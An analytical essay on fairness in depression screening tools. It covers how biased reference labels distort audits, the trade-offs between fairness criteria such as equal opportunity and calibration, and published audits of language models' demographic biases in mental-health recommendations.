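In *Differentiating pain-related distress from depression in people with persistent musculoskeletal pain*, Birkinshaw, Pincus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 597 patients in England with persistent pain, using the PHQ-9 and the 4DSQ, which scores distress and depression separately. The 4DSQ classed 207 people as distressed but not depressed, and 118 of them (57%) scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Those 118 made up 44% of all the patients who scored 10 or more.

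Both findings can be true. If pain makes someone sad, tired and sleepless all at once, scores on the PHQ items rise together, much as they do in depression, and an invariance test cannot distinguish the two. Birkinshaw and colleagues did not conduct diagnostic interviews, though, so their study shows that two questionnaires disagree but not which one is right. Only about 15% of the patients they invited replied. Until someone compares the PHQ with clinical interviews in people with and without pain, De La Rosa's claim about individual positive screens goes further than her evidence.

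The overlap may be smaller in other illnesses. *Using latent variables to improve the management of depression among hemodialysis patients* found only a little overlap between PHQ-9 items and the effects of dialysis, and concluded that the questionnaire was acceptable for those patients.

### Diagnoses in medical records

A diagnosis of depression gets into a medical record only if the person sees a clinician, describes the symptoms and is recognised as depressed. Depressed people who can't afford a visit, or who mention only back pain, therefore tend to be counted as not depressed. Records also contain mistaken diagnoses, probably including some that followed false alarms in DISCOVER. A tool trained on these records could learn to label similar people as depressed when they are not.

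Caldeira, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Inequality in the Prevalence of Symptom-Based Depression Versus Self-Reported Medical Diagnosis*, compared the two labels in a Brazilian survey of 87,187 adults. The Black group includes people who described themselves as brown:

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | Ever diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| White men | 6.2% | 6.5% |
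| Black women | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| White women | 14.3% | 17.5% |

After adjustment for factors such as income, education, region and recent medical care, symptoms were equally common in both racial groups, but Black adults had 23% lower odds of a diagnosis. In both groups, men had fewer diagnoses than women relative to their symptoms. The PHQ-9 covers two weeks and the diagnosis question covers a lifetime, so the columns should not match exactly, but that difference applies to everyone and doesn't readily explain a gap by race.

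More screening does not necessarily close gaps in diagnosis. *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis* (Ryckman, Peters and colleagues, 2026) studied 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana health system. Compared with White women, Black women had 23% higher odds of being screened but 40% lower odds of being diagnosed, and Asian women had 31% higher odds of being screened but 84% lower odds of being diagnosed. Women whose main language was not English showed a similar pattern compared with English speakers.

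Ryckman and colleagues did not compare women with the same symptoms, so fewer diagnoses could partly reflect less depression. They cite a Minnesota study that did make this comparison. Among women with high screening scores in pregnancy, Black women had 60% lower odds of a diagnosis than White women, though the gap did not appear after birth.

### How a missing diagnosis turns into a false alarm

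Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, including 100 who are depressed. All 100 have a diagnosis in the first group, but only 60 do in the second. A tool flags 85% of depressed people and 15% of well people in both groups, so it works equally well for each.

In the under-diagnosed group, the tool flags 51 of the 60 people whose depression has been diagnosed and 34 of the 40 whose depression has not. An audit that relies on medical records counts those 34 as false alarms, on top of the 135 real ones. As a result, the tool appears to raise more false alarms in this group, and a smaller share of its flags appear correct.

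Now suppose a different tool flags the diagnosed people just as often, but is no more likely to flag undiagnosed depressed people than well ones. It catches 6 of the 40:

| | Fully diagnosed group, either tool | Under-diagnosed group, tool that finds undiagnosed people | Under-diagnosed group, tool that overlooks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people really caught | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
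| Sensitivity according to records | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| False-positive rate according to records | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value according to records | 39% | 23% | 27% |

Judged against recorded diagnoses, the tool that overlooks undiagnosed people looks fairer because its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both groups. However, it misses 43 depressed people in one group and 15 in the other. The better tool appears to raise too many false alarms in the under-diagnosed group, but a developer who responded by raising the threshold for that group would miss more depressed people there.

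Training on the same records can also produce the worse tool. Training pushes a model's output towards the labels, and here 40 depressed people are labelled "well". If they tend to talk about pain and tiredness while diagnosed people talk about sadness, the model learns that pain and tiredness are not signs of depression.

The model can also go wrong if the undiagnosed people are no different from the diagnosed ones. In the records, depression looks 40% rarer in their group than it is. A model that can infer group membership, for example from speech, would lower its estimates to match. Someone with a true risk of 15% would get a score of about 9%, and a clinic with a threshold of 10% would not flag them. The score would look well calibrated when checked against the records.

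### Clinical interviews

An interview avoids some of these problems because the interviewer asks every participant about symptoms, whether or not they have ever seen a doctor. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues call interviews semi-structured if, like the SCID, they leave room for follow-up questions and judgement. In a fully structured interview, by contrast, the interviewer reads a script word for word and usually has no clinical training.

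The choice of reference interview changes how accurate a screening tool appears. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* summarises pooled results from about 44,500 people. The PHQ-9 detected 88% of the people classed as depressed by semi-structured interviews, but only 67% to 75% of those classed as depressed by fully structured ones. Its specificity was almost the same in each comparison.

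Wu, Levis and colleagues report in *Major depression classification based on different diagnostic interviews* that two common scripted interviews, the CIDI and the MINI, tend to misclassify depression compared with the SCID. In Qatar, researchers re-interviewed some CIDI respondents using the SCID. *Clinical reappraisal of the composite international diagnostic interview version 3.3* found that the CIDI had identified only 35% of the people whom the SCID classed as having ever had a major depressive episode. Adjusting the CIDI's scoring raised that to 52%.

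Even a careful interview can mislabel people if the definition of depression fits them poorly. In *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, Ronaldson, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026) looked for a history of depression among 502,140 people in UK Biobank. Black participants had 60% lower odds than White participants of being identified as ever depressed. They were less likely to be identified by a short online version of the CIDI, by general practice records, and by a combination of self-reports and hospital data.

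Among people with a history of depression, Black and South Asian participants less often reported long periods of sadness or loss of interest, the core symptoms in the diagnostic manuals. About 30% of Black and South Asian participants had mainly bodily symptoms, compared with 23% of White participants. South Asian participants also skipped more of the questions about other symptoms.

Ronaldson and colleagues consider three explanations: less depression in these groups, tools that fail to detect it, and under-reporting because of stigma. They favour the second, which fits the differences in symptoms. But UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and wealthier than average, and the symptom analysis included only 300 Black and 282 South Asian participants. Ronaldson and colleagues also cite British surveys that found more depression or related disorders in Black adults than in White adults. The size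 of the gap in UK Biobank is therefore poor evidence of how many cases clinicians miss.

### People who never get a score

A tool's sensitivity covers only the people it has assessed. If 60% of a group's depressed members complete a screening and the tool flags 85% of those, the programme catches 51% of all depressed people in the group.

Sattler found that Hispanic and Latino patients were less likely to fill in the form online, but everyone in the sample completed it somewhere, so the study can't show how many people an online-only clinic would never score. People with moderate to severe depression had 61% higher odds of completing it online than those with milder symptoms, which suggests an online form would miss a smaller share of the sickest patients.

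In Indiana, about one woman in ten had no screening score on record in the year before or after giving birth. Uninsured women had 26% lower odds of having a score than privately insured women, and women in small rural towns had 34% lower odds than women in cities. An audit that starts from completed questionnaires would leave out the women without scores.

### Building a better reference

The most useful remedy is to interview a sample from every group, including people the tool did not flag. In the French student data used by Dang and colleagues, only students who screened positive on four questions went on to a full assessment. Any depressed student those questions missed was therefore counted as not depressed, and a tool that correctly flagged that student would have had the result counted as a false alarm.

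Interviewing everyone usually costs too much, but interviewing a sample can be enough to check a cheaper label, as in Qatar. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within plus or minus 10 points, researchers need about 50 depressed people in each group. At a prevalence of 10%, that means 500 interviews per group if they choose people at random. They can do fewer interviews if they include a larger share of high scorers and weight the results to represent the whole group. Interviewers should speak the participants' languages and ask about pain and tiredness as well as sadness, or the new labels may have the same gaps as the old ones.

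Reporting results against more than one reference also helps show where a bias lies. If a tool in Brazil seemed to raise more false alarms among Black adults when judged by diagnoses, but not when judged by PHQ-9 scores, missing diagnoses would be a likely explanation. Agreement between references is less informative when they share a weakness. All three methods in UK Biobank identified fewer Black participants, but they all depend on people recognising and reporting their symptoms.

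## Which fairness criteria fit screening that leads to care

A screening tool can treat groups unequally even when every reference label is correct. Researchers have proposed many criteria for detecting this, and a tool that meets one usually fails another. Which criterion fits depends mainly on what happens to people the tool flags.

### Six criteria and the people they protect

Each criterion requires some number to be the same in every group:

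| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Who can complain if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people flagged | Members of a group that gets fewer flags, if flags bring something good |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | A depressed person whom the tool missed |
| Equal false-positive rates | Share of well people flagged | A well person whom the tool flagged |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and the false-positive rate | A missed patient or a wrongly flagged person |
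| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) | A flagged person who wants to know what the flag means |
| Calibration within groups | Share of people at each risk score who are depressed, which must also match the score | Anyone who gets a risk score, and the clinician who relies on it |

Demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates across groups, has the weakest case in screening. A perfect tool would fail it by flagging 15% of a group in which 15% of people are depressed and 5% of a group in which 5% are. Chouldechova (2017) considers this criterion better suited to hiring and admissions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on tools that predict reoffending. Unequal flag rates can still be a warning sign. If the labels undercount depression in a group, as recorded diagnoses seem to do for Black adults in Brazil, the error affects all the other criteria because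 they compare flags with labels, which demographic parity does not use.

Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a screening tool can satisfy the first without the second. If it is calibrated, about 20% of people given a 20% risk have depression, whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often in each group. If the flagged members of one group mostly have risks just above the threshold, while those of another have much higher risks, flags will be right less often in the first group.

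### Two groups with different prevalence

Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 people in group A, where 15% are depressed, and 2,000 in group B, where 5% are. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are 85% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people | 300 | 100 |
| Depressed people flagged | 255 | 85 |
| Well people | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| Well people flagged | 255 | 285 |
| Flags that are right | 50% | 23% |

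The tool meets equal opportunity and equalized odds. It fails predictive parity, because half of the patients it flags in group A are depressed, but only 23% of those it flags in group B are. A doctor who gave every flag the same weight would be too confident that flagged patients in B are depressed.

Suppose the developers improve the tool for B until half of its flags there are correct, as in A, with the same sensitivity. At a prevalence of 5%, that means a false-positive rate of 4.5%. The rate in A is still 15%, so the tool flags people without depression over three times as often in A as in B.

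Chouldechova gives the identity behind this conflict:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Here p is the prevalence in the group, so p × sensitivity is the share of the group who are depressed and flagged. For each of those correct flags there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, and dividing by 1 − p gives the false alarms as a share of the people who are well. If half of the flags are right and sensitivity is 85%, the false alarm rate is 0.176 × 1 × 0.85 = 15% for A and 0.053 × 1 × 0.85 = 4.5% for B.

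If two groups have different prevalence but the same PPV and sensitivity, their false-positive rates must differ unless the tool raises no false alarms. A tool could achieve predictive parity by wrongly flagging half of group A's well members, but this would lower A's PPV to 23% and benefit nobody.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. In depression screening, the result concerns whether three conditions can hold at once: scores are calibrated within each group, depressed people have the same average score in every group, and so do well people.

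A short calculation shows why the three conditions conflict. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its prevalence, p. Call the average score of depressed people x and that of well people y. Then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the prevalence must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

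Other researchers have looked for conditions weaker than calibration that might be compatible with equalized odds. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) found that equalized odds also conflicts with a rule that only requires the average scores of two groups to differ by as much as their prevalence does. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) found a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, that can hold together with equalized odds. However, such a score is not calibrated, so 20% would not mean a 20% risk in every group.

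### What moving the cut-off does

A clinic usually can't improve a tool for one group, but it can move the cut-off. The table below compares three policies for groups A and B. It assumes the scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the same gap between the average scores of depressed and well people in both groups. "Risk at the cut-off" is the chance that a person who barely gets flagged is depressed.

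| Policy | Group | Depressed people flagged | Well people flagged | Flags that are right | Risk at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | A | 85% | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| | B | 85% | 15% | 23% | 5% |
| Same share of flags right | A | 85% | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| | B | 58% | 3% | 50% | 23% |
| Same risk threshold | A | 90% | 21% | 43% | 10% |
| | B | 75% | 8% | 33% | 10% |

Predictive parity requires the clinic to raise the cut-off until half of B's flags are correct, and so miss 42 of the 100 depressed people in B instead of 15.

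If equalizing error rates puts the cut-off at 15% in group A and 5% in group B, a person with a 10% risk is flagged in B but not in A. Under the rule that sets a cut-off by the relative harm of the two errors, a 15% cut-off implies that a missed case is as bad as 5.7 false alarms, and a 5% cut-off implies that it is as bad as 19. The clinic would be weighing errors differently in the two groups without anyone having decided that it should.

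A single risk threshold treats people with the same risk alike, but it meets none of the criteria that compare how often the tool flags people in each group. At that threshold, the tool misses 10% of depressed people in group A and 25% in group B, and wrongly flags 21% of well people in group A and 8% in group B.

### The dispute over equal error rates

Much of the debate about these criteria grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both claims were correct, and they were compatible because the rearrest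 rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

The intuitive case for equal error rates is that the wrongly flagged person did nothing to earn the extra risk. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the criterion's appeal by saying that well-behaved members of the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", and the same argument applies to well people in group A.

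Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives a more cautious defence. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness is usually about how to act. Her example is a baby who had been in a house with a bat. The doctor thought rabies very unlikely but still recommended the injections, because an untreated case would be fatal. The decision depended on the harm of each error as well as the probability of rabies.

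Hellman therefore compares the balance of errors in each group, measured as the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate (the share of ill people missed). In her invented disease test, about 75% of positive results are right for both Greens and Blues. But the test misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues, and wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues. A court that convicted Black defendants on weaker evidence than White defendants would clearly be discriminating, and she argues that a different balance of errors for each group can amount to the same unequal treatment.

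She concedes that the ratio can mislead, because a group with more high-risk members will have more false alarms even if the tool applies the same rule to everyone. So she treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate whether the data are biased, and whether the tool uses the results of past injustice to justify treating people worse now.

The worry about biased data applies to depression too, because the labels undercount it in some groups. The worry about past injustice depends on what happens after a flag. If poverty has made depression more common in a group, extra flags help repair that harm when they lead to good care and add to it when they lead to a police visit.

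Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a lecturer whose B grades are right 80% of the time in each of two classes. In the first class, 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A wrongly get a B, a false-positive rate of 10%. In the second, 4 of the 10 who deserve an A wrongly get a B, a rate of 40%. But a wrongly graded student in the second class has no reason to wish he were in the first, because the lecturer would have graded his paper the same way there. Without such a reason, Long argues, the student has no grounds to call the difference in rates unfair.

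This measures the risk of error using only what the lecturer knows, which is the paper and the grade. A student who is sure he deserved an A might measure it differently, since four in ten of the students in his class who deserved an A got the wrong grade. Similarly, a clinic can't tell which of the people it screens are well, but some of those people may know that they are. The disagreement is partly about whose knowledge should count, and I doubt statistics can settle it. Still, Long's point about switching seems right for the individual, because moving the student to the other class would not have changed his grade.

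Long's other main argument matters more for health care. He asks what would happen if courts used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false-positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some would be refused money that White defendants with the same risk received. Similarly, if a flag brings the offer of an assessment, equalizing error rates means that a member of group B with a 10% risk gets the offer but a member of group A with the same risk does not.

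Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair prediction can violate almost every criterion, even when prevalence is equal. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads the labels and predicts heads for any chance above 50%. Chance then puts these people in two rooms:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
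| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions of heads, among tails people | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions of tails, among heads people | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |

In Hedden's example, the rooms have different sensitivity, false-positive rates and PPV, yet nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. Of the 11 criteria he considers, only calibration within groups must hold in this example. He concludes that violating the others is not unfair in itself, though it may be evidence of unfairness.

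Some critics reply that coins are a poor model for people. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper in which she, Viganò, Heitz and Loi argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden acknowledges that race or gender, unlike a room, can shape a person's circumstances and behaviour.

Depression screening also differs from the coin example because a tool's weakness may be avoidable, whereas nobody could have predicted the coins in room B any better. If a tool works poorly for Black users because its developers looked for signs of depression that fit White users, a missed patient has reason to object even if the scores are calibrated.

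### Calibrated scores and thresholds set by cost

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, are among the best-known critics of error-rate criteria. In a talk abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel recommends estimating risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks similarly. He warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, partly because an error rate averages over everyone, including people whose cases are clear, while the fairness of a threshold concerns the people close to it.

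Long's view is similar. He argues that thresholds should differ between groups when an error does more harm to one group than to another, as with uninsured patients who must pay for their own assessments, but not because prevalence differs.

Work on medical models also supports choosing thresholds separately from building the prediction model. The review *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues that compared ways of making health-care models fairer. Building fairness goals into training typically brought no greater net benefit, so they recommended training without those goals and adjusting the thresholds afterwards.

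The main weakness of this approach is that even a useless score can easily be calibrated. If a tool gave every member of group B a risk of 5%, it would be perfectly calibrated for that group. At a threshold of 10%, it would flag none of them and miss all 100 depressed people, while catching 90% of those in A. Goel accepts that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions, and Long adds that people can complain if a tool is less accurate than it could be. A clinic that relies on calibration therefore also needs to check how well the score separates depressed people from well ones in each group.

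Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. A clinic that counted only its own staff time would set a high threshold and call the result efficient, even if its patients would rather put up with more false alarms.

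*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a clinic introduces a model, and trying to raise the lowest. A group's net benefit can't exceed its prevalence, so a fair comparison has to account for prevalence. At the 10% threshold, the tool's net benefit is 0.115 out of a possible 0.15 in group A (77%) and 0.029 out of a possible 0.05 in group B (58%). That threshold is the best for both groups, so only a more informative score would raise B's net benefit.

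In this example, the choice of policy matters less than the philosophical dispute might suggest. Moving B from the cut-off that equalizes error rates to the 10% threshold raises its net benefit by about 0.002, which is equivalent to detecting two more cases per 1,000 people screened.

### Matching the criterion to what the flag does

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) recommends using fairness criteria to audit a clinical model only when the auditors can relate the results to the effects of the care that follows. Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) goes further, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes". That seems too strong for screening, where a missed case or a false alarm has fairly predictable effects once we know what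 a flag leads to.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that helps connect the two. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm. If depression justifies a benefit, depressed people in every group should have the same chance of receiving it, which is equal opportunity. If being well should protect someone from a harm, well people in every group should have the same chance of suffering it, which means equal false-positive rates.

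**An optional conversation.** When a flag only prompts a nurse or doctor to offer a talk, equal opportunity has the strongest case. This assumes that the talk leads to useful care and that a false alarm is a small burden in every group, which is why Dang and colleagues compared sensitivity. Lowering the threshold for everyone is usually the best way to narrow a gap in sensitivity. In the two-group example, lowering the risk threshold from 10% to 2% raises sensitivity to 98% in A and 93% in B, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. But the tool then flags half of the people in A who are not depressed, so the conversation has to be a very small burden.

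Auditors who check only equal opportunity can also miss a problem. Saciuk, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it as their only fairness criterion in *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*. They predicted which of 7,272 Israeli patients starting antidepressants would need a third line of treatment within two years. The share of these cases that their main model missed was 13 percentage points higher among poorer patients than among middle-income patients. When they fitted a version without pooling the records from two regions, the share missed was about 1 point lower among poorer patients.

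The two versions shared 23 of their 24 predictors. The 24th was socioeconomic status in the main model, where it lowered the predicted risk for poorer patients, and age in the other version. This difference probably explains most of the change. Poorer patients may have moved on to a third treatment less often because they got less care, in which case the main model learned from a biased label. But Saciuk and colleagues report no false-positive rates by group in their main text, so it is unclear how many extra false alarms came with the smaller gap.

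**An entry in the medical record.** A flag in the record can influence clinicians who never saw the screening, so the case for calibration within groups is strongest here. Hellman notes that equal predictive value matters most when the reader doesn't know which group a person belongs to. A doctor usually knows a patient's age and sex, but probably not how well the tool performs for that group. Recording "43% risk" is therefore better than recording "positive". In the example, under equal error rates, "positive" would be right half the time in A and 23% of the time in B.

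This assumes that most of the harm comes from readers who misjudge how strong the evidence is. If the entry itself does harm, for example by putting a pilot's medical clearance at risk, accurate numbers are not enough. In that case, the threshold for recording anything should be higher for the people an entry would hurt, as Long's argument about harms implies.

**A limited number of treatment places.** When places are scarce, each one given to a well person may keep a depressed person waiting, so false alarms and missed cases become about equally bad. Suppose the 4,000 people in groups A and B compete for 274 places:

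| | Places to A | Places to B | Depressed people treated in A | Depressed people treated in B | Total depressed people treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest calibrated risk first | 226 | 48 | 58% | 35% | 209 |
| Equal opportunity | 186 | 89 | 51% | 51% | 203 |

Ranking by calibrated risk treats the largest number of depressed people, and it is easier to justify than equal opportunity if treatment helps everyone equally and the tool predicts equally well in both groups. Some clinics could still reasonably choose equal opportunity, which would leave six additional depressed people without a place but raise the chance that a depressed person in group B gets one from 35% to 51%.

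The case for equal opportunity is much stronger if the tool works less well in one group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so few of their members reach the top of a ranking. In Hedden's coin example, if 12 prizes went to the people most likely to get heads, all 12 would go to room A, although ten people in each room get heads. The paper on subgroup net benefit suggests that a clinic whose limited capacity forces it to raise its threshold above the ideal can raise it less for the worst-served group.

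The case for equal false-positive rates is strongest when screening can trigger an intervention the person didn't ask for, such as a police visit, a forced assessment or an alert to a parent, because these can badly harm a well person. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy that gives flagged people a harsher penalty. The difference in average penalty between well members of two groups equals the increase in penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. Long allows that false alarms may do more harm when they are common in a community. Families who have seen several needless police visits might stop telling anyone about their distress.

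Even so, setting a high threshold for everyone removes most of the gap between the groups' false-positive rates. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the right threshold is 80%. In the example, the tool would then wrongly flag about 55 in every 10,000 well members of A and 9 in every 10,000 in B. The ratio between the two rates is larger than at a 10% threshold, but the gap falls from 13 percentage points to about half a point. The tool would also catch only 32% of depressed people in A and 15% in B, which may be a good reason not to use it this way. A clinic or school should use the goal of equal false-positive rates to limit the worse-off group's rate, because it could also equalize the rates by needlessly flagging more people in the other group.

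### A tool with two thresholds

In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026) encountered these conflicts with a tool for diagnosing autism in toddlers. They studied 639 children in an Illinois programme for developmental delays. The tool estimates the probability of autism from questionnaires, a caregiver interview and an observation of the child. It classes children below 0.50 as probably not autistic, those above 0.75 as probably autistic, and those in between as needing further evaluation. The team checked fairness only at the upper threshold, using 213 children held out of training.

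The tool mostly met predictive parity, except between children with and without cognitive delays. It failed equalized odds in every comparison, including those by sex, race and ethnicity. Sensitivity or specificity differed between groups by 10 to 25 percentage points, and the target was a difference of under 10.

Both results are weaker than they look. Only 41 of the 213 children did not have autism, and the tool wrongly flagged about six or seven of them, none of them girls. One more false alarm could lower a small subgroup's specificity by several percentage points. Predictive parity was easy to meet because 81% of the children had autism, so even if the tool had flagged every child, 81% of its flags would have been correct.

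Kaat and colleagues found that false alarms were more common among advantaged children, such as White children and those without cognitive delays, and suggest that the tool may underdiagnose other children. But fewer false alarms do not show that a tool misses more cases. Lower sensitivity would be better evidence, and those results were mixed, since the tool missed more cases among boys as well as among children with cognitive delays.

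The two thresholds arguably need different criteria. Equal opportunity is the natural test for the lower one, because a result below 0.50 may end the search for a diagnosis. Calibration and false-positive rates matter more for the upper one, because a result above 0.75 comes close to a label. Kaat and colleagues tested only the upper threshold, so they counted children in the middle band as missed, although the tool would have sent them for further evaluation. Sensitivity was 98% at the lower threshold and 90% at the upper one, so most of the apparent misses were in that band. Kintsugi Voice also had a middle band, and an audit could test its two thresholds separately.

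## Which groups audits find wrongly flagged or missed

To show whom a tool fails, an audit must report the share of depressed people the tool misses and the share of well people it flags in each group. The published results for Kintsugi Voice include both for each sex, and they show that it missed depressed men more often than depressed women and wrongly flagged well women more often than well men. Most other audits give a single figure per group, such as accuracy, or a ratio between groups, and readers often can't tell which error lies behind it.

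### Accuracy by sex, race and age

Zhu and colleagues broke down the accuracy of their five language models by group. The table shows their results for depression, judged against clinical interviews with 276 men and 278 women, about 78% of them White:

| Model | Men | Women | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 91% | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| LLaMA 3 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 74% |
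| DeepSeek | 85% | 72% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 79% | 74% | 76% | 68% |

All five models were more accurate for men. The team also calculated sensitivity and specificity within each group, but the appendix lists only accuracy, which depends heavily on what share of a group is depressed. Suppose the 81 depressed participants split between the sexes in the same ratio as depressed people worldwide (5.8% of women and 3.5% of men). Then 51 would be women and 30 men, and a rule that always answered "No" would be right for 82% of the women and 89% of the men. GPT-4.1 Mini's nine-point gap could therefore come almost entirely from depression being more common among the women.

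The overall results do show that GPT-4.1 Mini missed more than half of the depressed participants and raised few false alarms. Zhu and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between a model's answers and the diagnoses (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and never rose above 0.38 for any model or condition. With an accuracy of 86%, that is possible only if GPT-4.1 Mini caught at most about 35 of the 81 depressed people and wrongly flagged at most about 34 of the other 474.

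Given the same interviews and labels, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek made the opposite error, mainly raising false alarms about women. Both were 72% accurate among women, which is worse than always answering "No" unless at least 78 of the 81 depressed participants were women. A model does worse than that rule only when its false alarms outnumber its correct flags. If 51 of the 81 were women, each model wrongly flagged roughly 27 more women than it correctly flagged. Among men, LLaMA 3's false alarms and correct flags would have been about equal.

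All five models were also less accurate for non-White participants, by 3 to 8 percentage points. However, the models were tested on the same 120 or so transcripts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate studies. A difference in depression prevalence could again explain some of the gap. Accuracy showed no consistent pattern by age. GPT-4.1 Mini's best result was 93%, among people aged 65 or over, but only 40 participants were that old.

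GPT-4.1 Mini's written rationales suggest that it may also miss people who keep going to work despite being ill. Its rationales for missed anxiety cases mentioned coping, support or preserved functioning 1.3 times on average, against 0.7 for the cases it caught. For depression, the clearest difference was in mentions of impaired functioning, which averaged 0.16 for missed cases and 0.57 for those it caught. The interviewees included firefighters, whose work might encourage them to talk about coping, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare rationales between groups.

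Other studies have found differences by gender, age, race or language, including *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models...* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025), which used depression data in several languages. Audits cover language least, because most of them use only English.

### When a label alone changes the answer

A different kind of audit keeps the medical facts the same and changes only the description of the patient. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and eight open models this way on 500 emergency department cases. A language model wrote the cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case had one version with no social information and 23 versions that added a label, such as the patient's race, income, housing situation, gender identity or sexual orientation.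 The models answered four questions about each version, including whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

That question produced the largest differences. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment when the patient was unhoused than when the case had no label, and 41% more likely when the patient was a transgender man. Qwen-2-72B was 36% more likely to recommend one for bisexual patients. Phi-3.5-mini, a much smaller model, recommended assessments about 8% less often for Arab and Asian patients. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the version published in *Nature Medicine*, which used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds. That version also found that some models recommended more mental health evaluations because of the patient's background.

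Omar and colleagues also name Black patients among the groups that the models escalated. But their summary combines urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments, and the increase they describe for Black patients as a separate group is in urgency. The evidence that models recommend more mental health assessments is clearer for unhoused and low-income patients. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* tested ten models on similar questions about patients with bowel problems. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 63% higher for Black unhoused patients than for the control (95% confidence interval 33% to 99%), and significantly higher for unhoused patients of every race. The odds were also 49% higher for low-income patients, 48% higher for unemployed patients and 50% higher for Black transgender women.

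A higher rate of recommendations is not necessarily an error, because depression is more common in some groups. These invented patients have no diagnosis, so nobody can compute how many flags were false alarms.

One exception is *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. A tool that flags everyone in a group wrongly flags every well person in it, so the false-positive rate for those labels was 100% whatever the diagnoses. This is the clearest case of over-flagging in any of these audits.

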